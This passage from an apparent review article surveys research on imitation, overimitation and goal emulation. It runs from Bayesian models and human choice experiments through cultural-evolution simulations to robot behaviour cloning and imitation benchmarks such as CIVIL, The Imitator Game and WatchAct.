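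The species therefore differ in how they interpret the cues, which is harder to establish than a difference in whether they respond. Eye contact might make a capuchin pay more attention to an action without suggesting to the animal that it is being taught. If the children's response also came from attention, the teaching model would be unnecessary for them too. The best evidence against this attention explanation is the 2011 experiment, in which the naive experimenter also talked to the children throughout, named every action and reacted to the music.

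### Inferring the procedure behind a product

The models so far assume that the learner is looking for a particular sequence to repeat. A learner might instead infer a general procedure that also works on new materials. *Downloading Culture.zip* (Kleiman-Weiner, Sosa and colleagues, 2020) represents such procedures as short computer programs. Its simplest example is someone who turns the list 5, 3, 4, 1 into 1, 3, 4, 5. An observer who sees only the two lists can't tell whether the rule is to sort the numbers or to swap the first and last. If the person repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order, the observer can see that the rule is to sort them, and how to sort another list.

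The main task used necklaces of red and blue beads. The model's candidate programs choose beads at random, repeat a pattern or extend it, and then place the beads from left to right, from the outside in or at regular intervals. Shorter programs have higher prior probability. Bayes' rule also favours programs that could have produced the observed necklace but few others. For example, there are 32 mirror-symmetrical necklaces of ten beads in two colours, but only four that repeat the same pair of beads five times. An all-red necklace fits both rules, but it is eight times as likely under the repeated-pair rule if each rule produces its necklaces equally often.

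In simulations with ten programs, the model learned more accurately and from fewer examples when it was given the placement of each bead than when it was given only finished necklaces. In two cases, the steps for making one necklace were enough to identify the program with the highest confidence the model could reach. A single finished necklace was never enough. Observing the process makes the inference at least as accurate on average, though the paper states that this is always true. For example, a craftsman who habitually works from the outside in could mislead an observer about which necklaces are acceptable.

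The researchers then showed adults a craftsman from an unfamiliar culture making necklaces that had both repeating and symmetrical patterns. All participants saw the same finished necklaces, but some saw the beads added from left to right and others from the outside in. In the first experiment, 145 people judged whether new necklaces were acceptable. Those who had seen the outside-in method rated symmetrical necklaces relatively higher, while those who had seen the left-to-right method rated repeating ones relatively higher. In the second experiment, 46 people made their own necklaces. After watching the outside-in method, they were more likely to make symmetrical necklaces and to use that method themselves.

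Pure emulators would have responded the same way to both methods, because the product was identical. People who only copied actions would have had no basis for judging necklaces they had not seen anyone make. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that overimitation may likewise be a sometimes misguided attempt to find the logic behind an expert's actions. Their experiments don't test this, because the participants were adults and no step was useless.

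This model and the one for the musical toy both start with actions that are already separated, which was easy with the toy because the experimenter named each one. Everyday behaviour is continuous, so a learner must also decide where one action ends and the next begins. *Inferring Action Structure And Causal Relationships in Continuous Sequences of Human Action* presents a Bayesian model that jointly infers these boundaries and which actions have effects, since knowing which movements have effects helps to identify the actions.

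### Which puzzle-box findings the models explain

Causal inference explains several results that seem inconsistent with children copying everything. Children are less likely to copy a useless step that doesn't touch the box, which the model represents as a lower prior. They copy more when an adult offers to show them "how to get the toy out" than when she offers "one way", because the first phrase suggests that every step is part of the method.

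The models can also explain why learners don't always copy the majority. If causes are reliable, one success without a step shows that the step is unnecessary, however many people include it. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed an irrelevant action in front of four- to six-year-olds. The children tended to copy the majority, except when the majority performed the irrelevant action.

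Copying with the transparent box is harder to explain. Suppose that seeing inside lowers the prior probability that a step is needed from 0.3 to 0.02. A demonstration by the strictest teacher in the worked example would then raise it only to 0.17, instead of 0.81, so children should copy much less. But Horner and Whiten's children copied about equally with both boxes. Young children might infer less from seeing inside, or even a 17% chance might justify a step that takes a second. The first explanation can't fully account for the copying, because adults understand the box better than children do and copy more.

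The models fail most clearly when a learner already knows that a step is useless. Speidel and colleagues found that preschoolers added irrelevant steps even after a shorter method had worked for them. The models also have trouble explaining why children kept using a long method after a silent stranger had demonstrated a short one, since the stranger's success is as good evidence that a method works as a friendly adult's. Causal inference gives a child no reason to copy a step the child calls silly, to perform it after the box is open, or to object when a puppet leaves it out. Gelpi and Buchsbaum accept that uncertainty about causes can't explain overimitation by itself, and they add conformity and social norms to the explanation.

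One way to include these motives is to give the step a value of its own. If S is the value of performing it, perhaps because it is customary or pleases someone, a learner should include the step when:

P(needed) × V + S > cost

The models of the toy and the sticker box leave out S, so they provide no reason to copy once the probability reaches zero. *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences* (2023) describes an artificial learner with something like S. This learner can predict what each action will cause, but the value it assigns to a situation depends on the whole sequence that led there. It can therefore pass through unnecessary states when its task is to reach a goal, and the paper suggests a link between this behavior and overimitation.

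Adding S makes the account more realistic, but a high enough S would explain any copying. Researchers could estimate S separately by first letting children open the box without the useless step, so that P(needed) is close to zero, and then gradually increasing the effort the step takes until they stop performing it.

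## Choice experiments and simulations of when inferring goals pays

Mathematical models can show what a learner could conclude from a demonstration, but a learner who can both infer a goal and copy still has to choose which to do. Psychologists have studied that choice with repeated games in which adults watch someone make dozens of decisions and then make their own. The experimenter controls what each option yields, so a model can predict what a copier and a goal emulator would each do on every turn. In these studies, "imitation" means repeating a choice rather than a movement.

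### Slot machines with a hidden prize

In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019), 30 adults played such a game in a brain scanner, followed by another 30 in a repeat of the study. Three slot machines paid out green, red or blue tokens, and the colours on each machine showed the chance of getting each token. Only one colour was worth money at any time, and the valuable colour changed without warning. On two-thirds of the turns, participants watched videos of a partner who knew the valuable colour and always chose the better machine. On the other turns, they played for themselves.

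One machine was unavailable on each turn, which made it possible to tell the two strategies apart. Suppose green tokens are valuable and the left machine gives the most green, but it is unavailable, so the partner chooses the middle machine instead. When the left machine is available again, a participant who has inferred that green is valuable will choose it, while one who copies the partner will choose the middle machine. Participants never saw what the partner's tokens were worth, so they could not learn which machine had produced valuable tokens for the partner.

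The emulation model is a simple form of inverse planning. It tracks the probability that each colour is the valuable one, rules out colours inconsistent with the partner's choice, and allows a small chance that the valuable colour has changed. It then calculates each machine's value by multiplying the chance of each token by the probability that the token is valuable. The imitation model does not use the tokens. It moves a machine's value towards 1 each time the partner chooses it and towards −1 each time the partner passes it over.

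Participants' choices showed signs of both imitation and emulation. A model that combined the two strategies predicted 76.5% of choices in the first study and 74.9% in the second, using settings estimated from other participants. A model of imitation alone predicted about 71%, and one of emulation alone about 68%. Random guessing would have predicted 50%.

### Switching by reliability

The combined model gives each strategy a reliability between 0 and 1. Emulation is unreliable when the machines seem about equally good, either because the learner is unsure which token is valuable or because the machines pay out similar mixtures. Imitation is unreliable when the partner keeps making unexpected choices. The weight on emulation is then:

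weight = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reliability of emulation − reliability of imitation + bias)))

The bias is a person's standing preference for one strategy. With no bias, reliabilities of 0.8 for emulation and 0.3 for imitation give emulation a weight of 0.62. The largest possible difference in reliability raises that weight to only 0.73, so the model shifts the balance between the strategies but never switches completely.

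To test the rule, Charpentier and colleagues changed the valuable colour either once or five times in a block of 30 turns. Frequent changes make the partner less predictable, which should favour emulation. They also varied how much the machines differed. Machines with clear odds paid out their three colours 75%, 20% and 5% of the time, while those with more even odds paid them out 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. More even odds make it harder to use a goal, which should favour imitation. In the first study, the average weight on emulation was 0.60 with frequent changes and clear odds, and 0.47 with rare changes and more even odds. In the second study, the averages were 0.55 and 0.43.

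These averages are weaker evidence than they appear because the model calculates reliability mainly from the sequence of turns, so the weights would have moved in much the same direction whatever the participants did. A better test is how well each strategy alone predicted their choices. Emulation did better when the machines were clear, however often the valuable colour changed. Imitation did better when the machines were even and changes were rare, and neither did better when the machines were even and changes were frequent. The results were the same in both studies.

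### What the brain scans add

In both studies, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region low on the side of the frontal lobe, rose with the reliability of emulation. Activity also rose in the left temporoparietal junction, which researchers associate with thinking about other people's minds. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020) and its 2019 preprint also list the rostral cingulate cortex among the regions that tracked this reliability. Other regions responded when the partner's choice changed the likely value of the tokens, and areas involved in watching and preparing movements responded when the partner departed from an earlier choice. The brain may therefore update both strategies at once.

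The first study also linked the reliability of imitation to activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, but the second did not. Charpentier and colleagues therefore simplified the model so that it no longer uses the reliability of imitation. In the new version, people copy the partner's most recent available choice whenever emulation is unreliable. This version predicted 76.5% of choices in one data set and 76.2% in the other, but the researchers devised it after seeing both.

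In *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, Gonzalez and Chang warn that brain-imaging studies are usually too small to detect many real effects, so requiring a result to appear in two small samples will discard some true findings. The missing imitation signal could be one of those findings. They also doubt that models built for such a controlled task will work in real social life, where people react to each other.

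Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that emulation was least reliable when it was hardest to do, so the brain regions may have been tracking its difficulty rather than its reliability. Similarly, participants might have given up on emulation to save effort rather than because they expected it to fail.

### Boats, fish and tenfold stakes

If people copy to save mental effort, they should copy less when more money is at stake. In earlier experiments on individual learning, people planned more when rewards were larger, provided that planning earned more. Levy and colleagues tested whether the same is true of learning from others. They recruited 300 adults online and analysed data from 226. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks or seemed to choose at random.

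Their game replaced slot machines with three fishing boats and tokens with three kinds of fish. Each boat usually caught one kind and occasionally another, and participants knew which. Only one kind was valuable at a time. A virtual mentor knew which one and always chose the better of the two available boats.

Each of the eight blocks began with a sequence designed to distinguish the strategies. Suppose trout are valuable, and boat A catches trout 80% of the time and perch 20%, boat B catches perch 80% and carp 20%, and boat C catches carp 80% and trout 20%.

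| Turn | Boats available | Choice | What an emulator can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | Mentor takes C | Trout or carp are valuable |
| 2 | A and B | Mentor takes A | Trout are valuable |
| 3 | B and C | Mentor takes C | Trout are still valuable |
| 4 | A and C | Participant chooses | A is the better boat |

Someone who repeats the mentor's latest choice will take boat C, which has only a 20% chance of catching a trout. Someone who keeps a running score of the mentor's choices will also take C, since the mentor took it twice and A once. An emulator will take A, which has an 80% chance.

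On average, participants made the emulator's choice 62% of the time, and the median participant did so 75% of the time. The average alone does not show how much they imitated, because it could result from emulating on 62% of these turns and imitating on the rest, or from emulating on 24% and guessing on the rest. The evidence for imitation comes from models fitted to all the turns. A mixture of emulation and copying the mentor's latest choice, with a weight of about 0.64 on emulation, fitted better than emulation with random errors. This supports the simplified model that Charpentier's group had devised after its second study.

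In half of the blocks, Levy and colleagues announced a festival, during which valuable fish earned ten times as much. Festivals had no detectable effect on participants' choices. The odds of choosing as an emulator were about 2% lower during festivals (95% confidence interval roughly 23% lower to 24% higher), so a large effect is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

People may still consider effort when deciding how to learn, despite this result. The game displayed what each boat caught, so participants did not have to build a causal model, and Levy and colleagues suggest that inferring the mentor's goal may have taken too little effort for participants to avoid it. The largest possible bonus was only $3.50 for the whole session. A harder game with larger rewards might give a different result.

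### When emulation earned more in simulations

Before the experiment, Levy and colleagues simulated the game to find out when emulation earns more than imitation. They varied how often the valuable fish changed and how predictable each boat's catch was, and ran 250 simulations of 150 turns for each combination. Emulation gained more as catches became more predictable, because knowing the goal is most useful when one also knows how to reach it.

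The effect of changing goals depended on the kind of imitation. Compared with an imitator that kept a running score of the mentor's choices, emulation had the largest advantage when the valuable fish changed every five to ten turns. If the fish rarely changed, the running score had time to become accurate, and both strategies led to the same boats. If it changed almost constantly, both learners' observations were soon out of date.

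Emulation's advantage over a learner that copied only the mentor's latest choice was largest when the valuable fish hardly ever changed, and it shrank steadily as changes became more frequent. An emulator can combine evidence from many choices when the goal is stable, whereas a learner that remembers only one choice cannot benefit from that stability.

Levy and colleagues changed the valuable fish every six to seven turns to give emulation a large advantage over imitation. That rate suits a comparison with imitation based on a running score, but the participants seem to have fallen back on copying the mentor's latest choice. Compared with copying the latest choice, emulation would have helped them more if the valuable fish had changed less often. Frequently changing goals are therefore not a general reason to prefer emulation.

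### Deciding when to watch and whom to copy

People weigh costs when deciding whether to watch someone else. In an experiment from *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, 206 adults searched a maze for treasure. To pass a barrier, they had to find out which of several wizards held an amulet. Another player already knew which one but might be after a different treasure. At each step, participants could pay a small cost to watch the other player move or a larger one to make a move of their own.

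Participants watched the other player only as long as it was useful. In one maze they watched for an average of 2.9 steps, because the other player's first turn revealed which wizard had the amulet. When the researchers added two more wizards, the average rose to 7.0. Most participants did not watch at all when the other player could reveal nothing they needed, or when it was easier to check the wizards on their own.

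How long people watched correlated at 0.83 with the predictions of a model that inferred the other player's goal and compared the points lost by watching and by searching. The correlation fell to 0.28 without the comparison and to 0.20 without goal inference. Unlike in the fishing game, people responded strongly to the losses here, but they were losing points for each step rather than spending mental effort.

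Inferring goals can also help someone decide whom to copy. A traveller who cannot read a menu might order the same dish as a friend with similar tastes. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) tested this with 150 adults, who watched two computer characters collect coloured gems. Only one of the characters valued the gems as the participant did.

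In one test, 72 of the participants knew what each gem was worth and could see which way each character went, but could not see where the gems were. On each of two rounds, 63 (87.5%) took a path closer to that of the character who shared their preferences. When all the gems were new and their values unknown, 50 followed that character in one round and 55 in the next. These participants copied paths, but they had used each character's goals to decide which path to copy.

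The other 78 chose between two new characters. They had never compared these characters' preferences directly with their own, but had seen each make the same choices as one of the original two. In the first round, 52 followed the character that matched them. In the second round only 41 did, which is no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some were curious about the gem they had not yet tried.

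Participants may also have thought one character was more skilled, although the instructions described both as equally capable. A third of the 150 participants wrote that they had chosen at random at some point, so the task may have confused some of them. The result with hidden gems is still too strong to be due to chance.

### Populations in a changing world

A strategy that works for one learner may fail if everyone adopts it, because copiers need someone to find a good method first. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023) modelled this problem over many generations in *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*.

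Everyone in the model chooses between two actions. One leads to a good outcome worth β and the other to a bad outcome worth −β. In each generation, a shock occurs with probability Δ and randomly reassigns the outcomes to the actions. Individual learners always find the right action, but learning reduces their payoff to β − κ. Action copiers avoid this reduction by repeating the action of a random member of the previous generation. After a shock, a copied action is right only half of the time, so its average payoff is zero.

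Let s be the share of the population that copies actions. A copier does well if there is an unbroken chain back to an individual learner with no shock along the way. Adding up chains of every length gives the copier's average payoff:

β(1 − s)(1 − Δ) ÷ (1 − s(1 − Δ))

The population settles where copiers and individual learners earn the same, which happens when:

s = (κ − Δβ) ÷ (κ(1 − Δ))

If β is 1, κ is 0.4 and Δ is 0.2, then s = 0.2 ÷ 0.32 = 0.625, so 62.5% of the population copies. Copying an individual learner directly contributes 0.3 to copiers' average payoff. Copying someone who copied an individual learner contributes 0.15, the next longer chain 0.075, and so on, for a total of 0.6. Individual learners also get 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In this version of the model, copying therefore leaves the population no better off than if everyone learned alone. When Δ reaches κ ÷ β, here 0.4, copying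 is no longer worthwhile.

Roberts-Gaal and Cushman then added goal copiers, who incur a penalty λ for working out what someone was trying to achieve and how the world now works. Their example is a baker who knows how a loaf should turn out and can adjust the baking at high altitude, unlike one who has memorised a recipe. Even if a shock has just swapped what the two actions lead to, a goal copier still reaches the outcome the other person reached.

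However, the copied goal may be wrong. If an action copier repeats an outdated action and gets the bad outcome, a goal copier who learns from that person will aim for the bad outcome and reliably achieve it. With the numbers above, seven out of eight people in the settled population get the good outcome, so a newcomer who copies goals will copy the right one seven times out of eight and earn an average of 0.75 − λ. If λ is less than 0.15, this is more than the 0.6 that everyone else earns.

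Repeating the calculation for other values of Δ shows why goal copying can become more advantageous as the world becomes less stable. In the table, β is still 1, κ is still 0.4, and goal copiers are still assumed to be rare.

| Chance of a shock | Share who copy actions | Goal copier's payoff before paying λ | Highest λ worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
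| 0.3 | 36% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 or more | 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Frequent shocks drive out action copiers and leave more individual learners, who always have the right goal. Goal copiers benefit because they are less likely to learn from someone with an outdated action.

Roberts-Gaal and Cushman simulated populations of 120 to test what happens when goal copiers are common. When working out a goal cost less than learning alone, more frequent shocks nearly eliminated action copiers, while goal copiers and individual learners increased. With λ at 0.3 and κ at 0.4, either action copiers or goal copiers remained common however often shocks occurred. Individual learners took over only when learning alone cost almost nothing, and action copiers took over when learning alone and working out goals both had extremely high costs.

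*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* describes simulations in which learners work out for themselves which social information is useful. As the environment became more variable, the learners gave less weight to what others did and more to the payoffs others received.

Shocks in Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model change what each action leads to, but the good outcome remains good. In the games with slot machines and boats, the machines and boats are known, but which token or fish is valuable changes. Inferring a goal protects a learner only if the goal is still worth pursuing. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman acknowledge that their goal copiers would not be protected if the value of the outcomes changed instead.

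### Messages about bait and fish

The model predicts that a stable world favours passing on procedures and a changing one favours passing on goals. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) tested this prediction with 1,093 people in 12 groups, each with six generations of about 15 people. Participants read a message from the previous generation, chose between baits 12 times, and could then edit the message for the next generation. Messages from people who had chosen better baits were more likely to be passed on.

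In half of the groups, each bait kept catching the same fish. In the others, the baits swapped fish every generation, but each fish kept its value. Participants did not know that the baits could swap fish or that messages from better performers had an advantage. They saw a market price for each catch, but it did not help them tell which bait was best. They therefore had little basis for deliberately designing messages to suit a changing environment.

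By the last generation, 96% of messages in the stable groups mentioned bait and 24% mentioned fish. In the changing groups, 79% mentioned fish, as predicted, but 80% also mentioned bait. Most of those explained which bait caught which fish instead of just recommending a bait. This was sensible from the writer's point of view, because the pairings had stayed the same throughout the writer's turns, but they were wrong by the time anyone read the message.

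Choices improved over the generations in the stable groups but not detectably in the changing ones. The confidence intervals for the two trends overlap a good deal, so the experiment does not establish that the stable groups improved faster. Participants also learned from written advice, so they could read which fish a fisherman wanted instead of having to infer it from watching him. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people pass on in different environments than about whether observers copy or emulate.

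### From following an expert to knowing the maze

In Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model, a social learner either copies an action without understanding it or makes the effort to work out the goal. Simulations by Keßler and colleagues suggest that a learner can also start by following someone and then gain flexible knowledge from its own experience.

The learners searched a 10-by-10 maze with four possible reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. Each learner had 20 attempts. An expert that had practised in the maze 120 times searched alongside it for the first ten attempts, then disappeared.

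Some learners, called followers, mixed their own preferred move with whichever move would bring them closer to the expert. Others gave extra value to any move they saw the expert make, a rule based on *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*.

Keßler and colleagues gave each social rule to two types of learner. Model-free learners only updated the value of moves they had made or seen the expert make. Model-based learners also built a map of where each move led and used it to rehearse moves between real ones. "Model-based" here describes how a learner uses its own experience, not whether it infers anyone's goals.

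While the expert was present, all the social learners outperformed those that searched alone. After it left, the model-free followers' performance fell sharply, below that of model-free learners that had never had an expert. They had spent their attempts near the expert's routes, so they knew little about the rest of the maze, and they had no map to plan with. Model-based followers kept improving and eventually overtook the learners that had given extra value to the expert's moves.

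Among model-based learners, the social learners' maps also resembled the expert's more closely than the maps of those that had searched alone, especially near the rewards. The expert's moves led the social learners to useful parts of the maze, and they learned the layout from what happened there rather than receiving the expert's map directly.

This knowledge remained useful when the task changed. After Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards, all the model-based learners did worse at first but recovered. When they moved the starting positions, model-based social learners still outperformed model-based learners that had searched alone. The model-free followers' performance collapsed in both tests.

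The collapse may partly reflect how the researchers tuned the learners. They tuned the followers to do well during the ten attempts with the expert, but tuned the lone learners on all 20 attempts, which would encourage the followers to depend on the expert. The model-free followers also judged their distance from the expert as if the maze had no walls, while the model-based followers used their maps. The two kinds of follower therefore differed in how well they could follow as well as in how they learned.

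The simulations show that a learner can acquire flexible knowledge from an expert without inferring its goals. They do not show that this works as well as goal inference, because none of the learners inferred goals. The expert valued the same rewards as the learners, so following it was bound to lead them to rewards they valued. A learner following one of Taylor-Davies's characters whose preferences differed from its own might not reach such rewards. The walls also never moved, so the learners never had to replace an outdated map.

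Keßler and colleagues suggest that these results may help explain why humans overimitate and chimpanzees do not. Copying without understanding is less risky for a learner that can later use the experience to plan, and humans may rely on such planning more than chimpanzees do. Little research has examined this kind of planning in other primates, so the suggestion is speculative.

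## Tests of robots and other artificial imitators

Engineers can use demonstrations to train robots to copy actions or infer goals. The simulated learners that followed an expert through a maze only had to choose moves on a grid, but a robot also has to interpret camera images and handle objects.

### Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

Behaviour cloning is the machine counterpart of action copying. In a common version, a person steers a robot arm through a task several times while the robot records camera images and its own movements. Training then adjusts a policy until it gives the recorded movements a high probability in the situations where they occurred, but the policy contains no information about what the movements are for.

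Suppose every demonstration consists of two taps on the lid of a jar followed by a twist. The taps leave the lid unchanged, so a policy that depends only on the current scene has the same chance of tapping before and after them. Two of the three actions demonstrated in that scene are taps, so the best-fitting policy taps with probability 2/3 and twists with probability 1/3. It taps twice on average, but it taps exactly twice only 15% of the time and skips the taps 33% of the time. A policy that also takes the last few moments as input can reproduce the sequence exactly. Both policies learn the taps whether or not they help to open the jar.

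The machine counterpart of goal emulation is to infer a reward through inverse reinforcement learning and then look for a policy that obtains it. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) connects this method and policy copying to research on apes. It describes most imitation learning in machines as policy copying, and suggests that inverse reinforcement learning could provide a computational account of emulation. In its example, the floating peanut task, an animal that copies the demonstrator's walk to the water will fail if it can now reach the water only by climbing, but one that has learned to raise the water level can still get the peanut.

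Inverse reinforcement learning is a good parallel to goal emulation, but a weaker one to what apes did in that task. It usually starts with a model of how the world works, whereas the chimpanzees needed to learn that water would raise the peanut. A closer counterpart would be a robot that already has a goal and learns from the demonstration how objects behave.

Ghost displays are also hard to adapt to these methods. Torresan and Baltieri explain that learning from recorded experience requires a record of which action produced each change, but in a ghost display the object moves by itself, so there is no action to record. In 2024 they knew of no technique that could turn such events into usable training data.

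Behaviour cloning differs from children's imitation in several ways. A child has to work out which of its own movements match those of another body, while a robot whose teacher steers its arm gets the movements directly. Children often copy after one to three demonstrations, but according to *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, behaviour cloning requires hundreds or thousands for each task. Children also leave out actions that look accidental, whereas a cloned policy will reproduce a teacher's regular slips unless someone removes them from the data.

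A robot also has no wish to belong, so it has no social motive to copy a useless step, but its user may still care how it does a task. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table may want it to carry the plates level and leave the guests' glasses until last, even if the table would end up just as clear either way.

### Right action, wrong cue

A cloned policy can also produce the right movements in response to the wrong thing. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give the example of a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl always stands next to the cup during the demonstrations, the robot may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl, an error that will go unnoticed until the bowl moves. Relying on cues that merely accompany the right action is called causal confusion. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine drew attention to it in 2019 with the example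 of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings from that car may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when someone steps into the road.

Causal confusion resembles overimitation in that the learner treats something irrelevant as if it mattered. A child who overimitates adds an unnecessary action but usually still gets the toy. A causally confused robot performs a necessary action in response to a misleading cue, so it can fail completely as soon as that cue changes.

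More varied demonstrations help with both problems, though not equally. Once the robot has seen the cup in many places relative to the bowl, a policy that follows the bowl fits the data badly, so training will move away from it. Varied sequences also helped some preschoolers find the short way to make a toy play music, but evidence about causes does not remove a social reason for copying.

Torresan and Baltieri discuss causal confusion alongside Horner and Whiten's finding that chimpanzees copied useless steps more when the box was opaque. The comparison is loose, because the chimpanzees were uncertain about an action's effect, while a robot with causal confusion misidentifies what prompted the action.

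In Dai and colleagues' remedy, the teacher indicates what matters by sticking small printed cubes on the important objects and describing the task aloud, for example by saying "pick up the cup". Software finds the marked and mentioned objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. The robot learns its policy from these edited images. A separate network then learns to extract the same information from unedited images, so the robot can later work without markers or spoken hints.

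In one simulated task, robots learned to pick up a red block from the left and right sides of a table. After 120 demonstrations, robots trained with CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the centre, where no demonstration had placed it, while robots trained with five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, the CIVIL robots had also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position. These may have included blocks in the centre, so the markers and spoken hints may not fully explain the difference.

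Dai and colleagues also built misleading cues into four tasks for a real robot arm. During training, for example, a tomato can was always present when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it had to scoop meat. During testing, these objects appeared at random. After only 10 or 20 demonstrations of each task, CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than two other methods on all four.

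These hints resemble pedagogical cues, but they identify which objects matter rather than which steps are needed. A robot trained this way would ignore the bowl beside the jar but would still tap the lid if its teacher always did.

### The Imitator Game

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested how well robots cope when their surroundings differ from those in a demonstration. The robot gets a video of a person doing a task and its own camera view of a scene. Nobody tells it what the task is or how much the scene has changed. There are four levels:

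| Level | What changes | Example with a tea bag | What the robot can still match |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing important | The same tea bag in the same place | The movement |
| L1 | The positions of objects | The tea bag is somewhere else | The final state of each object |
| L2 | An object, but not its kind | Loose tea leaves | The task of making tea |
| L3 | The kind of object | Matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose, a hot drink |

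Zhou and colleagues relate these levels to mimicry, end-state emulation, goal-directed imitation and the use of analogies to solve problems. They use these terms only as labels and don't claim that any robot attributes goals to people.

The training data consist of more than 20,000 pairs of clips, each matching a human demonstration with a robot doing the same task. About 11,700 pairs show a real two-armed robot that a person controlled through virtual reality, and the rest show a simulated one. The pairs cover more than 50 tasks from homes, shops, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories. All four levels use the same human clip, and only the robot's scene changes.

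Zhou and colleagues trained nine models, some in several versions, on 15, 30 or 45 of the tasks. Four models used a detailed written description of the human video, and the other five used the video itself. The researchers then tested the models on five tasks from the training data and five new ones. In simulation, software checked whether the robot had reached the goal. For the real robot, people compared videos of two unidentified models with the human demonstration and judged whether each had succeeded.

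The best model succeeded on 81% of simulated attempts at familiar tasks. When the models had to copy a new task from watching a person, without further training, none exceeded 13%. The best of four models tested on a real robot reached 29%, but people judged those attempts, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

Ten demonstrations of each new task made a large difference. The table shows success rates in simulation for five of the models. Zhou and colleagues also trained each model on the ten demonstrations alone, to measure how much the earlier training on paired clips contributed.

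| Model | No training on the new tasks | Ten demonstrations only | Paired clips, then ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 3% | 21% | 67% |
| XSkill | 10% | 35% | 73% |
| ACT | 2% | 76% | 84% |
| π0.5 | 9% | 80% | 85% |
| RDT-1B | 7% | 35% | 21% |

The paired clips greatly helped GR00T and XSkill, but ACT and π0.5 learned most of what they needed from the ten demonstrations. Of the 15 model versions, 12 did better with the paired clips, and 14 did better after earlier training on 45 tasks than on 15 tasks. More data therefore made most models quicker to teach, but they still weren't good at learning from a video alone.

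### The drop at the last level

Zhou and colleagues trained a real robot on ten demonstrations of each new task, then had it attempt the tasks. From these attempts, they conclude that performance is stable from L0 to L2 and collapses at L3.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
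| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

XSkill accounts for about two-thirds of the average drop between L2 and L3. Without it, the average falls only from 33% to 29%. Each model made 75 attempts at each level, which is enough to show that XSkill's drop is real but too few to establish drops of four or nine points for the others. "Collapse" is a good description of what happened to XSkill, the best model, but the other three scored too low at the earlier levels to fall very far.

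The cause of the drop is also uncertain, because the substitute objects at L3 may be harder for a robot to handle. Zhou and colleagues could test this by showing the robot a video of a person using the substitute. If the robot still failed, the problem would be handling the object, not working out the purpose.

Success at L3 is also ambiguous. The robot received the same amount of training for every level, and each task had only one substitute object. It could have learned what to do with the matcha powder from its ten demonstrations, without inferring anything from a video of someone steeping tea. Success on new tasks without further training would be much better evidence of goal inference, but the models did worst on those tasks.

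The Imitator Game rewards a robot for achieving the purpose of a demonstration, but it doesn't test whether the robot keeps a step that is necessary for a reason it can't see. A robot that made manioc bread without first grating the root might produce a convincing loaf and get full marks. Evaluators also rate how well the robot imitated the person, from 0 to 10, but they judge from videos, so they would miss a hidden effect too.

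Zhou and colleagues left L3 out of several tasks, such as pouring medicine, stirring a liquid in a beaker and opening a laboratory container, because a substitution would be dangerous or make no sense. The omissions are sensible, but they exclude some of the cases in which a robot would most need to detect when not to improvise.

### WatchAct

*WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates understanding a demonstration from carrying out the response. Its benchmark has 3,000 videos of people moving objects on a table, each with an instruction and a matching simulated scene. The robot may have to repeat the person's sequence of actions, reverse it, finish an incomplete task, correct a mistake or interpret a gesture. For example, if someone takes several spice jars out of a drawer, a robot told to put everything back must remember where each jar came from.

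A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, writes a plan using only the actions pick, place, open and close. Software then checks whether the plan would work. Four people who wrote plans from the same material succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro. Newer models have since appeared, so this gap may now be smaller.

WatchAct scores copying and inferring intentions separately, which makes it unusually relevant to the comparison with children.

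| Task | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the person's sequence | 97% | 33% | 30% |
| Work out the task from gestures | 93% | 21% | 18% |
| Work out what an unclear instruction refers to | 97% | 20% | 43% |

Neither repeating sequences nor making inferences was clearly easier for the models. GPT-5.4 was better at repeating sequences than at either kind of inference, while Gemini was best at interpreting unclear instructions. Repeating a sequence still requires a model to recognise each action and remember the order. GPT-5.4's overall success rate fell from 36.7% when the correct plan had two actions to 7.2% when it had six.

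The copying task in WatchAct is also narrower than imitation in children. A plan can specify that the robot picks up a cup and puts it on a plate, but not how it moves its arm. It also can't include a tap or a stroke, so most of the useless steps in puzzle-box experiments could not appear in WatchAct. In the terms used in animal research, a robot that succeeds has reproduced the objects' movements.

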